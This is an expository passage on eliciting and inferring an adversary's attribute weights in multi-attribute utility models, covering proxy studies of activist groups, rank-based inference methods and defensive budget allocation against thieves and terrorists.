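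For some attackers the error is severe. The lone thief, who can't enjoy the loot in prison, has kS = 0 and kF = 0.6. Starting from failure and capture, he sees no value in success alone, so swing weighting gives him a weight of 0 on success and 1 on staying free. A defender who used those weights would predict that he never commits a theft with any risk of capture, but he would commit one if the risk were low enough.

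The analyst can catch this by asking the questions again, this time starting from success and freedom. The thief then loses 1 − kF = 0.4 if he fails and 1 − kS = 1 if he gets caught, which gives weights of about 0.29 and 0.71. The two sets of weights agree if kS and kF sum to 1. They also agree if kS and kF are equal, whatever their sum, so in that case the analyst needs a gamble question too.

Points for swings also differ from utilities in that they don't involve chance. The detective judges only how much more the gang wants one improvement than another. Decision analysts call a scale built from such judgments a measurable value function. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, Smith and Dyer (2021) suspect that many people in their field don't understand the concept well, and note that some popular books never mention it.

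The difference matters when the attacker dislikes risk. The cautious thief with savings of 60 had weights that summed to 1 in money but 1.4 in utility. An analyst who treated swing points as utilities could miss such an interaction.

### Trade-offs and prices

In the trade-off method, the analyst describes two attacks that differ on both attributes and adjusts one number until they are equally good. For instance, one attack might have a 0.9 chance of success and a 0.5 risk of capture, while another has a 0.6 chance of success. The analyst asks the detective how low the second attack's risk of capture would have to be for the gang to like both equally. If the detective says 0.2, the gang would accept a 0.3 lower chance of success in exchange for a 0.3 lower risk of capture, so under an additive utility the weights are equal, at 0.5 each.

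Her swings gave success a weight of 0.625, which predicts plan A, while her trade-off for the same gang predicts plan B. Such disagreements are common. *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, published in 1991, reports a study in which 200 people weighted the attributes of possible sites for American nuclear waste by four methods: swings, trade-offs, *pricing out* (in which the analyst converts every attribute into money) and direct ratios of importance.

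People were least consistent with themselves when they used trade-offs. Pricing out gave weights unlike those from the other methods, but they were the closest to weights obtained earlier from managers at the Department of Energy. Swings and ratios gave fairly consistent weights that agreed quite well with each other but were less close to the managers' weights. The paper recommends trade-offs, with careful questioning to remove inconsistencies, combined with pricing out.

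That comparison with the managers resembles the test a proxy has to pass, but the 200 people gave their own preferences rather than guessing the managers', so some of the mismatch may be real disagreement about nuclear waste.

A detective may be better at estimating what a gang would pay for something than at judging how it trades off success against capture, because gangs pay for things. Suppose a gang would pay up to 2,000 for a lookout who cuts the risk of capture by ten points, and up to 3,000 for a tip-off that raises the chance of success by ten points. The weights on success and avoiding capture are then in the ratio 3 to 2, so success gets a weight of 0.6. What the gang actually paid would be only a lower limit on what it was willing to pay.

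### Weights from a ranking of the attributes

An expert who is reluctant to give all these numbers may still be able to rank the swings. If there are only two attributes and the expert ranks success first, its weight must lie between 0.5 and 1. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average is 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for avoiding capture.

If a gang ranks success above staying free and staying free above cost, the weights that fit this ranking fill a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The triangle's centre, which is the average of its corners, gives weights of 0.61 for success, 0.28 for staying free and 0.11 for cost. Analysts call these rank-order centroid weights, and Edwards and Barron's SMARTER procedure uses them. In general, the attribute ranked *j*th out of *n* gets a weight of (1/*j* + 1/(*j* + 1) + … + 1/*n*) / *n*.

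The weight at the centre of the range can give a different prediction from many of the other weights in it. If the detective ranks success first, the central weight on success is 0.75, which predicts plan A, as do 86% of the weights that fit her ranking. If she ranks staying free first, the central weight on success is 0.25, which predicts that the gang stays out, but only 57% of the weights that fit this ranking give that prediction, and the other 43% predict plan B.

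Adding an attribute also changes how the model trades off the others. With two attributes, the gang accepts three points of capture risk for one point of success. When cost is added and ranked third, it accepts only 2.2, although its attitude to prison has not changed. The gang would therefore accept a plan that offered ten more points of success for 25 more points of capture risk, at the same cost, in the two-attribute model but reject it in the three-attribute model.

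*Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, published in 1996, compared three formulas that turn ranks into weights. All three were good at picking the best option, and the one called the centroid was the most accurate. More recent evidence is less favourable to it. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* tested eight methods against a large sample of weights that analysts had obtained in real projects. A formula called sum reciprocal, which gives the attribute ranked *j*th a weight in proportion to 1/*j* + (*n* + 1 − *j*)/*n*, came closest to those weights on average. A simpler rule, which makes each weight 0.716 times the one above it, performed just as well.

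| Formula | Two attributes | Three attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-order centroid | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.52, 0.30, 0.17 |
| Fixed ratio of 0.716 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 |

The two newer rules give flatter weights, which can change the prediction. If staying free ranks first, the centroid gives success a weight of 0.25, and the model predicts that the gang stays out. The other two rules give it 0.33 and 0.42, and the prediction is that the gang chooses plan B. The people sampled were weighing their own decisions, so the sample can't show whether a robber's weights are just as flat.

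An analyst can ask an expert for numerical weights or only for a ranking, and the better choice depends on how large the errors in the numbers are likely to be. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998) simulated people who know their own weights but report them with random errors. Numerical ratios led to better decisions than ranks when the errors were small or moderate, and the two methods did equally well when the errors were large. Both led to much better decisions than equal weights.

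A proxy probably makes large errors, which is a reason to ask her only for a ranking. But the simulation assumed that errors were as likely to be too high as too low. If a proxy consistently underrates something the adversary cares about, she may also rank it too low.

### Two animal-rights groups

John and Rosoff tested whether proxies make this kind of error, using two animal-rights groups that practised civil disobedience. For each group, a research assistant learned as much as possible from its website and published writings, without speaking to anyone in it, and then answered as its proxy. The researchers compared the proxy's answers with those of one person in the group.

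One group wanted above all to change the public's attitude to eating animals. The proxy named ten objectives, which fell under increasing the group's power, reducing cruelty and improving the group's public image. The insider, an employee who worked separately with one of the researchers, named six objectives. John and Rosoff judged that the proxy had captured the same concerns in different words.

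The two models had four campaign options in common, and their expected utilities for these correlated at 0.81. Undercover investigations ranked first in the proxy's model and a close second in the insider's. Demonstrations ranked first in the insider's model and resembled an option the proxy had called a publicity stunt. However, corporate campaigns and print advertisements scored high in the proxy's model and low in the insider's.

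The correlation of 0.81 is based on only four points. Two unrelated sets of four scores would show a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in five.

The insider and the proxy both gave media attention the largest weight, but the insider gave it 41% and the proxy only 18%. Some of this gap may arise because the insider divided the total among six objectives and the proxy among ten, so an equal split would have given 17% and 10%. Their scales may also have contributed. The insider's measured things the group could observe, whereas nearly all of the proxy's measured percentage changes from the present. A weight means little without the range of its scale, so we can't say exactly how much the proxy underrated media attention.

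The study of the other group avoids this problem because its insider accepted the proxy's seven campaigns, eleven attributes and all 77 scores, and supplied only weights and attitudes to risk. The insider's weights correlated with the proxy's at 0.59. The proxy put the most weight on reducing illegal kills of animals, while the insider again put the most on media attention. Their attitudes to risk were also quite different.

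The resulting utilities correlated at 0.58, and a campaign on Antarctic whales came first in both models. John and Rosoff found little agreement about the other six campaigns. The shared first choice is weaker evidence for the proxy than it looks, because both models used the proxy's scores, and a campaign that scores well on most attributes will come first under many different sets of weights. Even without shared scores, two people choosing at random from seven campaigns would agree one time in seven.

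John and Rosoff describe the agreement across both studies as moderate to strong. With two groups, two proxies and two insiders, the studies can show that a proxy working from public sources may partly approximate an insider's judgements, and usefully so, but not how well proxies do in general or whether an expert with access to intelligence would do better than a research assistant.

The insiders may not have been right either. Each gave one person's view of the group, and John and Rosoff don't claim to know which model was closer to the group's average. They cite research in which people asked about their own objectives left out almost half of the important ones, so an outsider may produce a fuller list. A larger study could compare several insiders from the same group. If two of them agreed no better than 0.59, the proxy would have matched the insider as well as a fellow member would.

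### Objectives that escape a proxy

In both studies the insider gave media attention much more weight than the proxy did. John and Rosoff's explanation is that political groups don't advertise their desire for publicity. A group that campaigns about animals, for example, talks about animals on its website. Both insiders insisted that media attention was an end in itself, though the researchers had assumed it was a means to some greater end. The researchers suspect that most politically active groups are similar, and they advise analysts to look for hidden objectives and for stated ones that deserve more weight.

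Misjudging the weight an attacker gives to publicity can lead to a wrong prediction about whether he wants to avoid capture. The earlier attacker who wanted a public trial gets full publicity if he succeeds and is tried, and a quarter of it if he succeeds and is never identified. Suppose publicity has a weight of 0.41 and the rest is divided equally between success and staying free. Succeeding and getting caught is then worth 0.295 + 0.41 = 0.705, and succeeding and staying free is worth 0.59 + 0.41/4 = 0.69, so he slightly prefers to be caught. If publicity has a weight of 0.18, the values are 0.59 and 0.865, and he strongly prefers to escape. The difference between the proxy's weight and the insider's would be enough to reverse a prediction about whether the threat of arrest deters him.

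Attackers might also hide their feelings about prison. A group that praises sacrifice has good reason not to publicise its members' fear of arrest, and a proxy who read only its statements would set the weight on staying free too low. The 2014 studies provide little evidence on this. The second included the level of fines among its eleven attributes, but fining an organisation is very different from imprisoning a person, and civil disobedience often involves accepting arrest.

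John and Rosoff wrote that nobody had previously published research on the validity of proxy utility models, and later work has mostly checked lists of objectives rather than weights. The fullest check is a study of ISIL by Siebert and colleagues, who compared objectives from interviews and presentations by 59 experts with those from leaders' speeches and the internet. The lists were similar, but the internet yielded many more of the followers' personal objectives.

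The experts may have learned about the leaders from those same speeches, so the similarity doesn't prove that either list is complete. The missing personal objectives matter more here, because they would include an individual's wish to stay out of prison.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between a proxy and an insider for a violent group. Former members and convicted offenders could serve as the insiders, although prison may have changed how they feel about capture.

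More proxies would help show how far experts disagree, but each needs training before answering questions about weights. Wang cites this burden as a reason to ask experts only which targets an adversary would find more attractive, and to infer the weights from their answers.

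## Inferring weights from rankings of targets

A detective who can't put a number on how much a gang values its freedom may still know which of two warehouses the gang would rob first. According to Wang, many intelligence experts have no quantitative training and don't know multi-attribute utility theory, but they are comfortable saying which targets look more attractive. Analysts can infer the weights from these rankings, just as market researchers ask customers to rank products and then work out how much each feature matters to them.

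Neslo (2011), in *Discrete Decisions with Model Validation using Probabilistic Inversion*, adds that people choose between whole options, never between attributes. An analyst can also check a model built on rankings, because weights inferred from some rankings should predict the others.

Ranking targets can stop an expert from overlooking the range of an attribute. In Wang's data on American cities, Jersey City has 13,044 people per square mile and New York has 8,159. An expert who weighted population density heavily might not realise that this makes Jersey City a prime target, but she would probably notice if she had to put it at the top of a list. Once the analyst has inferred the weights, he can also score cities she never ranked.

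### How a ranking narrows the weights

A gang that weighs success against staying free prefers plan A if its weight on success, *w*, is above 4/7, and plan B if *w* is between 2/7 and 4/7. Suppose an analyst first treats every *w* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If a detective says that the gang would choose A, the analyst keeps only the values from 4/7 to 1, which average 0.79. If a second detective says B, the analyst, using only her answer, keeps the values from 2/7 to 4/7, which average 0.43.

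If the analyst trusts the detectives equally, he assigns half the probability to each range, and the mean is 0.61. A defender who used only the mean would predict plan A every time, although this distribution makes the two plans equally likely.

The model becomes useful when conditions change, since until then it only returns the detectives' own predictions. If the defender raises plan B's risk of capture from 0.2 to 0.5, attackers with *w* below 3/7 stay out and the rest choose plan A. The probability that *w* is below 3/7 is 1/4, so she can expect plan A with probability 3/4 without consulting the detectives again.

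A full ranking of the three options narrows the weights further.

| Ranking, best first | Weight on success |
|---|---|
| Stay out, B, A | 0 to 2/7 |
| B, stay out, A | 2/7 to 3/7 |
| B, A, stay out | 3/7 to 4/7 |
| A, B, stay out | 4/7 to 1 |

No weight produces either of the other two orders. For instance, an attacker who prefers A to staying out must have a *w* above 3/7, so he also prefers B to staying out.

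A ranking is informative only if choosing between targets means trading one attribute against another. Suppose three warehouses offer chances of success of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and chances of staying free of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Every attacker ranks them in the same order, so the detective's ranking gives no information about *w*. Wang warns of a milder form of this problem. When attributes are highly correlated, small changes in the data can change the inferred weights a lot.

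The inference also depends on which risks the expert used to rank the plans. The earlier attacker with a *w* of 0.45 chose plan A because he thought capture was half as likely as it really was. A detective who knew this could correctly rank A first, but an analyst who used the true risks would conclude from that ranking that *w* was above 4/7.

### Probabilistic inversion

With several attributes and many experts, the analyst can no longer work out the ranges by hand. Wang describes two general methods for this case. Probabilistic inversion starts from a chosen distribution over weights and looks for the closest distribution that reproduces the experts' rankings. If two-thirds of the experts rank a target first, two-thirds of the attackers drawn from the new distribution must also rank it first, and the proportions must match for every other target and rank.

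The method measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. It is zero if nothing has changed. Minimising it preserves the starting distribution's relative odds among weights that give the same ranking. In the example, the method multiplies the probability of every *w* above 4/7 by 7/6 and that of every *w* between 2/7 and 4/7 by 7/4, and rules out the rest. The distribution therefore stays flat within each range.

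In practice, a computer draws many sets of weights, works out how an attacker with each set would rank the targets, and adjusts the probabilities of the draws until the rankings match. Neslo illustrates the adjustment with ten draws, each starting with a probability of 0.1. Half of the people choose the first of three options, but it ranks first under only two of the ten draws, so the computer raises the probability of each of those two to 0.25. The third option ranks first under five draws, but only 20% of the people choose it, so the computer lowers the probability of each of those five to 0.04.

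The computer then corrects the draws in the same way for a second set of options. This disturbs the first match, lowering the first option's share from 50% to 44%. The computer alternates between the two sets, and after 17 rounds both match. If the model cannot match all the experts' rankings, Neslo uses a related algorithm that finds the closest possible fit.

Analysts can also infer distributions for models that aren't weighted sums. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) presents a general method that covers the Choquet integral. One version of this integral adds a term for each pair of attributes, based on the lower of their two scores. If success and staying free are each scored 0 or 1, the lower score is 1 only when the attacker succeeds and stays free, so this term is the interaction term.

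A ranking can reveal such an interaction. Every weighted sum gives the lone thief's two plans the same value. If a detective is sure that the thief would prefer the warehouse, where success and freedom occur together, the interaction term must therefore be positive.

### Bayesian density estimation

Bayesian density estimation treats each expert's whole ranking as one observation and combines these observations with the defender's own judgment. The analyst starts with a distribution over the weights that represents what the defender believed beforehand. For each expert, the analyst restricts this distribution to the weights that would produce that expert's ranking, then averages the restricted distributions with the original one.

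The defender sets a "self-trust" number, α, equal to the number of experts she thinks her own belief is worth. With *K* experts, her original distribution gets a share of α/(α + *K*) and each expert's gets 1/(α + *K*). If she counts herself as one expert alongside the two detectives, each of the three gets a third. The mean weight on success then falls from 0.61 to 0.57, and staying out, which neither detective ranked first, gets a probability of about 10%.

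Self-trust also makes the number of experts matter. If α is close to zero, one detective who ranks A first produces the same distribution as ten who do. If α is 1, the mean weight is 0.64 after one such ranking and 0.76 after ten. Wang suggests that a defender with only a few experts could set α fairly high.

### Why the two methods can disagree

When α is close to zero, the two methods give the same result if there is only one expert or if all the experts give the same ranking, because both keep exactly the weights that fit that ranking. They also give the same result for the two detectives, since each first choice corresponds to its own range of *w*.

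They can differ when experts give different rankings of several targets. Probabilistic inversion uses only the share of experts who put each target in each place, so it does not account for which placements came from the same expert. Wang illustrates this with two invented groups of three experts. Target 1 is best on attribute 1 and worst on attribute 2, target 2 is the reverse, and target 3 is halfway between them on both.

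| Group | Rankings | Mean weight on attribute 1, probabilistic inversion | Mean weight on attribute 1, Bayesian density estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1-2-3, 2-3-1, 3-1-2 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| B | 1-3-2, 2-1-3, 3-2-1 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

In both groups, each target is ranked first once, second once and third once, so probabilistic inversion gives the same result for both. But one expert in group B ranks the targets exactly in order of attribute 1, and one in group A ranks them exactly in order of attribute 2. Bayesian density estimation captures this difference because it uses each expert's complete ranking. Probabilistic inversion gives the result that Bayesian density estimation would give if all six experts were in one group.

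The lost information matters most when experts split into groups that disagree. Wang invented five experts who ranked the top ten of 20 American urban areas, using expected property loss from terrorism and population density as the known attributes. The three who put Jersey City above Chicago also put Orange County above Newark, and the other two reversed both pairs. Jersey City and Orange County are denser than Chicago and Newark respectively but have lower expected property losses, so the two preferences together suggest a heavy weight on density.

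Bayesian density estimation gave the weight on density a distribution with two peaks, one for each camp. Probabilistic inversion put most of the probability between those peaks. *Expert Elicitation of Adversary Preferences Using Ordinal Judgments* describes it as an advantage of both methods that they record disagreement instead of pressing experts to reach a consensus, but Bayesian density estimation recorded it much better in this case.

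Wang argues that two peaks make sense when many experts form camps, because a new expert would probably join one of them. Wang adds that a defender with only a few experts may not want her results to depend so heavily on their differences. In simulations with random rankings, Bayesian density estimation produced several peaks more often than probabilistic inversion, but each did so in fewer than 30% of runs, even when the camps held nearly opposite views.

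### Testing whether the list of attributes is complete

Suppose the detective ranks A first, staying out second and B last, which no weight on success can explain. Perhaps plan B would mean working with a rival gang. Wang adds an unobserved attribute to represent anything that matters to the attacker but that the defender hasn't identified. Each target has an unknown score on this attribute, which could initially be anything from 0 to 1, and the attribute has its own weight. This makes any ranking possible. If the inferred weight on the unobserved attribute is high, the known attributes explain the ranking badly and the list of known attributes is probably incomplete.

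In *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, Wang and Bier (2012) tried this test on ten American urban areas. They began with expected property loss and population, then added yearly air departures and daily traffic on each area's busiest bridge. They invented the experts and their rankings.

| Invented expert | Top five, in order | Last | Unobserved weight without transport | Unobserved weight with transport |
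|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York, Chicago, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Washington | Houston | 31% | 24% |
| 2 | Chicago, Los Angeles, New York, Houston, Boston | Philadelphia | 40% | 18% |

Expert 2's first four cities are the four with the most air departures, in the same order, and the fifth, Boston, has the busiest bridge. Philadelphia has the least bridge traffic of the ten. The transport attributes therefore explain this ranking well.

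The result for expert 1 is harder to interpret, because adding any attribute leaves less weight for the unobserved one. If the analyst starts with an even distribution over all possible sets of weights, as Wang does in other examples, the unobserved attribute's average weight starts at 33% with two known attributes and 20% with four. Expert 2's figure falls from well above this starting average to slightly below it. Expert 1's drop from 31% to 24% may reflect only the longer list of attributes, since the figure moves from slightly below the starting average to slightly above it.

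The test is also weak when the expert ranks few targets. Suppose there is one known attribute, and the expert ranks two targets in the order that attribute predicts. The average weight on the unobserved attribute falls only from 0.50 to 0.46, because a match between two targets could easily be luck. Wang's rule of thumb, also for one known attribute, is that this weight becomes negligible after a perfect match on about 15 targets.

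An analyst can use the inferred scores on the unobserved attribute to guess what it is. When a second invented group ranked the 20 urban areas, Los Angeles scored higher on it than expected, while Bayesian density estimation put Seattle and Jersey City lower. Wang suggests that the missing attribute might be a large entertainment industry, which the analyst could add before running the model again. If the scores inferred from a detective's ranking of warehouses were high for those near the gang's home, he might add distance. But it is easy to think of something that a few targets have in common, so he should test the new attribute on rankings that weren't used to choose it.

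### When experts disagree about direction

Some experts may think that a terrorist group wants as many deaths as possible, while others think that heavy casualties would reduce its support or provoke massive retaliation. Wang accommodates both views by allowing weights to be negative, and requires their absolute values to sum to 1.

In another invented group, all five experts ranked Las Vegas among the ten most attractive of the 20 cities, although it has the lowest population density and little property at risk. If weights can't be negative, the model can account for this only through the unobserved attribute. When negative weights were allowed, probabilistic inversion gave a probability of 1 that higher density made a city less attractive to the attacker, Bayesian density estimation gave 0.86, and the unobserved attribute accounted for less of the rankings.

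Wang suggests that such an attacker might want to cause economic damage without killing many people. But the data list Las Vegas at only 40 people per square mile, which must include a good deal of desert, and a real attacker might choose the city because it is famous. A negative weight can therefore fit a ranking well even if the attacker has no wish to avoid deaths.

Wang then combined this group with another in which some experts thought density attracted the attacker, and the weight on density ranged from negative to positive. A defender needs to see that spread. If half her experts put the weight at 0.3 and half at −0.3, the average is zero, and she could wrongly conclude that the attacker doesn't care about density.

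### How many targets an expert has to rank

Inferring weights would save little work if experts had to rank every target. Wang therefore ran simulations to compare the weights inferred from a single simulated expert's top few targets with those inferred from the full ranking. The simulations used 10, 20 or 50 targets and two, four or seven known attributes, with random attribute scores and rankings.

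When the expert ranked about half the targets, the distance between the two sets of weights was usually below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang calls this moderately reliable, which seems generous, because a distance of 0.3 is equivalent to moving 0.3 of the total weight from one attribute to another. If the weight on success changed from 0.5 to 0.8, the predicted attack would switch from plan B to plan A. The results were better with fewer attributes. With only two, the top five of 50 targets were enough for quite reliable weights.

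### Trials with real rankings

Wang also reports a trial with real proxy experts, graduate students who knew about terrorism and came from countries where support for it is relatively common. They ranked eight attack scenarios, which the researchers described by seven known attributes and an unobserved one. For one proxy, Wang compares the utilities inferred by probabilistic inversion with those from John and Rosoff's method, in which the proxy answers questions about weights directly.

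Pneumonic plague, a dirty bomb and a blister agent were the three least attractive scenarios under both methods. A chlorine tank explosion, an improvised explosive device and food contamination had fairly high utilities under both. A nerve agent and aerosol anthrax scored high when Wang inferred the weights from the ranking, but much lower when the proxy gave the weights directly.

Two random rankings of eight scenarios would share the same bottom three only one time in 56, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. However, both sets of answers came from the same person, so the agreement is evidence that the proxy was fairly consistent, not that terrorists think the same way. Wang proposes using the disagreements as a check, by asking the proxy whether he trusts his ranking or his weights more.

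The trial also gave some support to using partial rankings. For one proxy, Wang repeated the calculation with only the top three scenarios and the bottom one, and the utilities were close to those from the full ranking.

A larger set of real rankings comes from marine science. Neslo fitted weights for five criteria, such as the area affected and the recovery time, to the answers of 64 experts who had picked the five greatest and five smallest of 30 threats to coastal ecosystems. For 23 of the threats, some other threat was at least as bad on every criterion, so a weighted sum with positive weights should never put any of the 23 first. The experts put one of them first 22.4% of the time, compared with about 77% expected from random choice.

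Neslo fitted the weights to the experts' first four choices and used them to predict the fifth. The predictions followed the general pattern of the answers, but some errors were large. Even for the rankings used in fitting, the model estimated that 44% of experts ranked rising sea temperatures first, when 34% did.

A defender could check her own experts the same way, by setting aside some of their rankings and trying to predict them. This would expose a poor choice of attributes, but not a mistake that all her experts shared. The marine scientists were giving their own opinions, whereas a detective has to guess the gang's.

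## Choosing a defence when the adversary's weights are uncertain

The company with a shop and a warehouse deterred its thief by posting its one guard at the warehouse on 60% of nights and at the shop on the other 40%. That plan depended on knowing his exact weights, which were 0.5 on success, 0.3 on staying free and 0.2 on cost. If the company knows only their order, with success first and cost last, it can no longer predict which raid he will choose. It can still estimate how likely each raid is under each plan and choose the plan with the smallest expected loss.

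### From weights to attack probabilities

As in the simulations described earlier, a computer draws sets of weights at random and counts how often each option is best. With no guard on duty, a thief with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 raids the shop. With 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 he raids the warehouse, and with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 he stays at home. If all sets of weights in the right order are equally likely, he raids the shop in about 43% of draws, raids the warehouse in 54% and stays at home in 4%. With 1,000 draws, the typical sampling error in each figure is less than two percentage points.

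The company then repeats the count for each way of posting the guard. As before, it loses 10 from a successful raid on the shop and 4 from one on the warehouse.

| Nights with the guard at the shop | Raids shop | Raids warehouse | Stays at home | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard anywhere | 43% | 54% | 4% | 4.1 |
| 0% | 84% | 0% | 16% | 5.9 |
| 40% | 54% | 17% | 29% | 3.4 |
| 75% | 1% | 88% | 11% | 1.6 |
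| 100% | 0% | 96% | 4% | 1.9 |

Placing the guard at the shop on 40% of nights, which kept the original thief at home, is now only slightly better than having no guard, because most thieves who put more weight on success raid the shop. The best plan places the guard there on about 75% of nights and is a little better than the zero-sum plan, which places the guard there every night.

Levine gives formulas for calculating such probabilities without simulation, and offers the results as inputs to risk assessments that would otherwise use experts' direct estimates. When the guard moves, an expert who estimated the chance of a raid on the shop directly has to estimate it again, but a description of the thief's trade-offs can be reused because those stay the same.

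### Dividing a budget among targets

Wang and Bier's 2011 paper, *Target-Hardening Decisions Based on Uncertain Multiattribute Terrorist Utility*, presents a game for larger problems of this kind. The defender divides a budget among several targets. If she spends *x* on a target, an attack there succeeds with probability e^(−λ*x*), where λ measures how effective the spending is. With λ = 0.02 and spending in millions of dollars, each million cuts the chance of success by about 2%.

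The attacker sees how much the defender spends on each target and attacks the one with the highest product of his chance of success and the target's value to him. That value is an additive utility over several attributes. The defender is uncertain about the weights and cannot observe one of the attributes. For example, the attacker might value one target at 0.8 and another at 0.4. If the defender spends 50 million on the first and nothing on the second, the attacker's chance of success is 0.37 at the first and 1 at the second. The products are about 0.3 and 0.4, so he attacks the second.

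Extra spending on a target never makes an attack on it more likely if other spending stays the same, because for any set of weights the extra money lowers that target's product and doesn't change the others. Wang also proves that no finite budget can reduce any target's risk to zero if every combination of weights and unobserved scores is possible. There is always some chance, perhaps tiny, that the attacker cares almost entirely about the unobserved attribute and that the target scores far above the rest on it. An attack on an unlikely target therefore doesn't contradict the model.

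The defender can also learn from such an attack. She keeps only the weights and unobserved scores that would have led the attacker to choose that target, just as an analyst keeps only those consistent with an expert's ranking.

If the defender knows exactly how much the attacker values two targets, her own valuations hardly affect how she divides her budget between them. As she moves money from target 2 to target 1, her loss falls as long as he keeps attacking target 1. Once he switches to target 2, moving more money only makes his attack there more likely to succeed. She should therefore stop where he switches, whatever each target is worth to her. Wang credits this result to Powell.

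Uncertainty smooths out the switching point and gives the defender's own valuations more influence. In one of Wang's examples, target 1 has the best score on the only known attribute and target 2 has the worst. The budget is 100 and λ is 0.1. The weight on the known attribute and the targets' scores on the unobserved attribute are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the defender values target 2 a quarter as much as target 1, her best plan is to spend about 43% of the budget on target 2. This share rises to about 47% if she values the two equally and 51% if she values target 2 four times as much. If she knew that the attacker valued target 1 twice as much as target 2, she would spend about 47% on target 2 in all three cases.

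The shares differ so little because the budget is large enough that an even split cuts the chance of success at either target to under 1%. Still, target 2 gets a good deal of money even though it has nothing to attract the attacker on the known attribute. Spending on less obvious targets like this is called hedging. Bier, Bonorato and Wang (2013), in *Achieving Realistic Levels of Defensive Hedging*, find that hedging typically increases when the attacker's objective is non-monotonic, as it would be if he wanted more damage only up to a point. They also note that decision makers are likely to insist on some hedging.

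### When greater certainty comes with a larger loss

Wang gives an example in which a defender's expected loss can rise as she becomes more certain about what the attacker wants. Again target 1 is best on the known attribute and target 2 is worst, but now the defender knows the weight on that attribute. The higher this weight is, the less the unobserved attribute matters and the more confidently she can predict an attack on target 1.

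The table compares the two extremes, for a budget that would cut the chance of success from 1 to 0.37 if she spent it all on one target.

| Loss from a successful attack on targets 1 and 2 | All weight on the unobserved attribute | All weight on the known attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 10 and 1 | 1.49 | 3.68 |

If the targets are equally valuable, being certain which one the adversary will attack helps the defender because she can spend all her money protecting it. If target 1 is worth ten times as much as target 2, she still spends everything on the target he will attack, but that target is now certain to be target 1. When she couldn't predict his choice, her spending on target 1 usually diverted him to target 2.

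The loss rises because the attacker is different, not because the defender knows more. If she learned an attacker's weights, she could still divide the money as she would have without knowing them. Because the attacker in this game reacts only to what she spends, learning his weights can't raise her expected loss on average, though she may learn that she faces a larger loss than she had thought.

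### Adding capture to the game

The budget game has no attribute for capture. A failed attack is worth nothing to the attacker whether he escapes or is caught, and he can't choose not to attack, so he attacks somewhere whatever his weights are. Defence in the game can make attacks fail or move them elsewhere, but it can't prevent them.

Including ease of escape in each target's value would not fix this, because that value is multiplied by the attacker's chance of success, so escaping after a failed attack would still count for nothing. The model needs a separate term for avoiding capture, and it must include the option of not attacking. By the earlier rule, the attacker then attacks only when *w* × P(success) exceeds (1 − *w*) × P(capture), where *w* is his weight on success.

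The defender can discourage the adversary by lowering his chance of success or raising his risk of capture. Suppose an attack has a 0.8 chance of success and a 0.2 risk of capture, so he attacks if *w*, the weight he puts on success, is above 0.2. Stronger locks would cut the chance of success to 0.4, and cameras would raise the risk of capture to 0.4. Either measure would raise the threshold to 1/3, so both would deter the same adversaries. Unlike the cameras, the locks would also halve the chance of success for those who still attack.

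Suppose the defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds, the locks cost 0.3 and the cameras cost 0.1. The table shows her expected loss plus her spending, assuming *w* is uniformly distributed over each range.

| Attacker's weight on success | No measure | Locks | Cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

She should buy the cameras if she is confident that attackers put at least as much weight on their freedom as on success. If she has no idea of their weights, the locks are safer, because part of their benefit doesn't depend on what the attacker wants. Against attackers with *w* above 0.5, the cameras are a waste of money. (The comparison leaves out any benefit from having a captured attacker off the streets.)

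The result that more defence never attracts an attack still holds if the attacker dislikes capture. It can fail for an attacker who wants a public trial, since better cameras may make a target more appealing to him.

### How much defence is enough to deter

If the attacker can choose not to attack, the defender must consider how much spending would deter him. In *Target-oriented utility theory for modeling the deterrent effects of counterterrorism*, Bier and Kosanoglu (2015) point out that most game models don't treat deterrence explicitly, so a defender who uses them may spend more than she needs to deter the attacker. Their model uses target-oriented utility theory, which values a level of performance by the probability that it reaches an uncertain target. Here the target is the amount of spending needed to deter the attacker, which the defender doesn't know.

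The defender can't be sure how much spending will deter the attacker, partly because the attacker's weights are uncertain. Suppose an attack has a 0.8 chance of success and a 0.2 risk of capture, and spending *x* on locks multiplies the chance of success by e^(−0.1*x*). If the attacker puts weight *w* on success and 1 − *w* on avoiding capture, they give up once *x* reaches 10 × ln(4*w* / (1 − *w*)), where ln is the natural logarithm. That is 5.4 if *w* is 0.3, 13.9 if it is 0.5 and 27.7 if it is 0.8.

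Suppose these three weights have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a successful attack costs the defender 60. If she spends 13.9, she deters the attacker with probability 0.8. If he attacks anyway, he succeeds with probability 0.2, so her expected cost is 13.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 60 = 16.3. Spending 27.7 would deter all three types, but the extra 13.8 would reduce her expected losses by only 2.4.

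A defender who ignored deterrence would assume that an attack was certain and choose *x* to minimise *x* + 48e^(−0.1*x*), which gives a spend of 15.7. Her true expected cost would be 17.7, because the extra 1.8 of spending deters no one else and does little to stop the one attacker who is not deterred.

### Adversarial risk analysis

In the budget game, the defender is unsure what the attacker wants but assumes that he estimates the chances of success as she does. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks dropped that assumption in 2009, when they introduced adversarial risk analysis. In their method, the defender treats the attacker's utilities and beliefs as random. For each defence she might choose, she draws both many times and finds his best attack for each draw. She then uses the share of draws in which each attack is best as the probability of that attack in her own decision.

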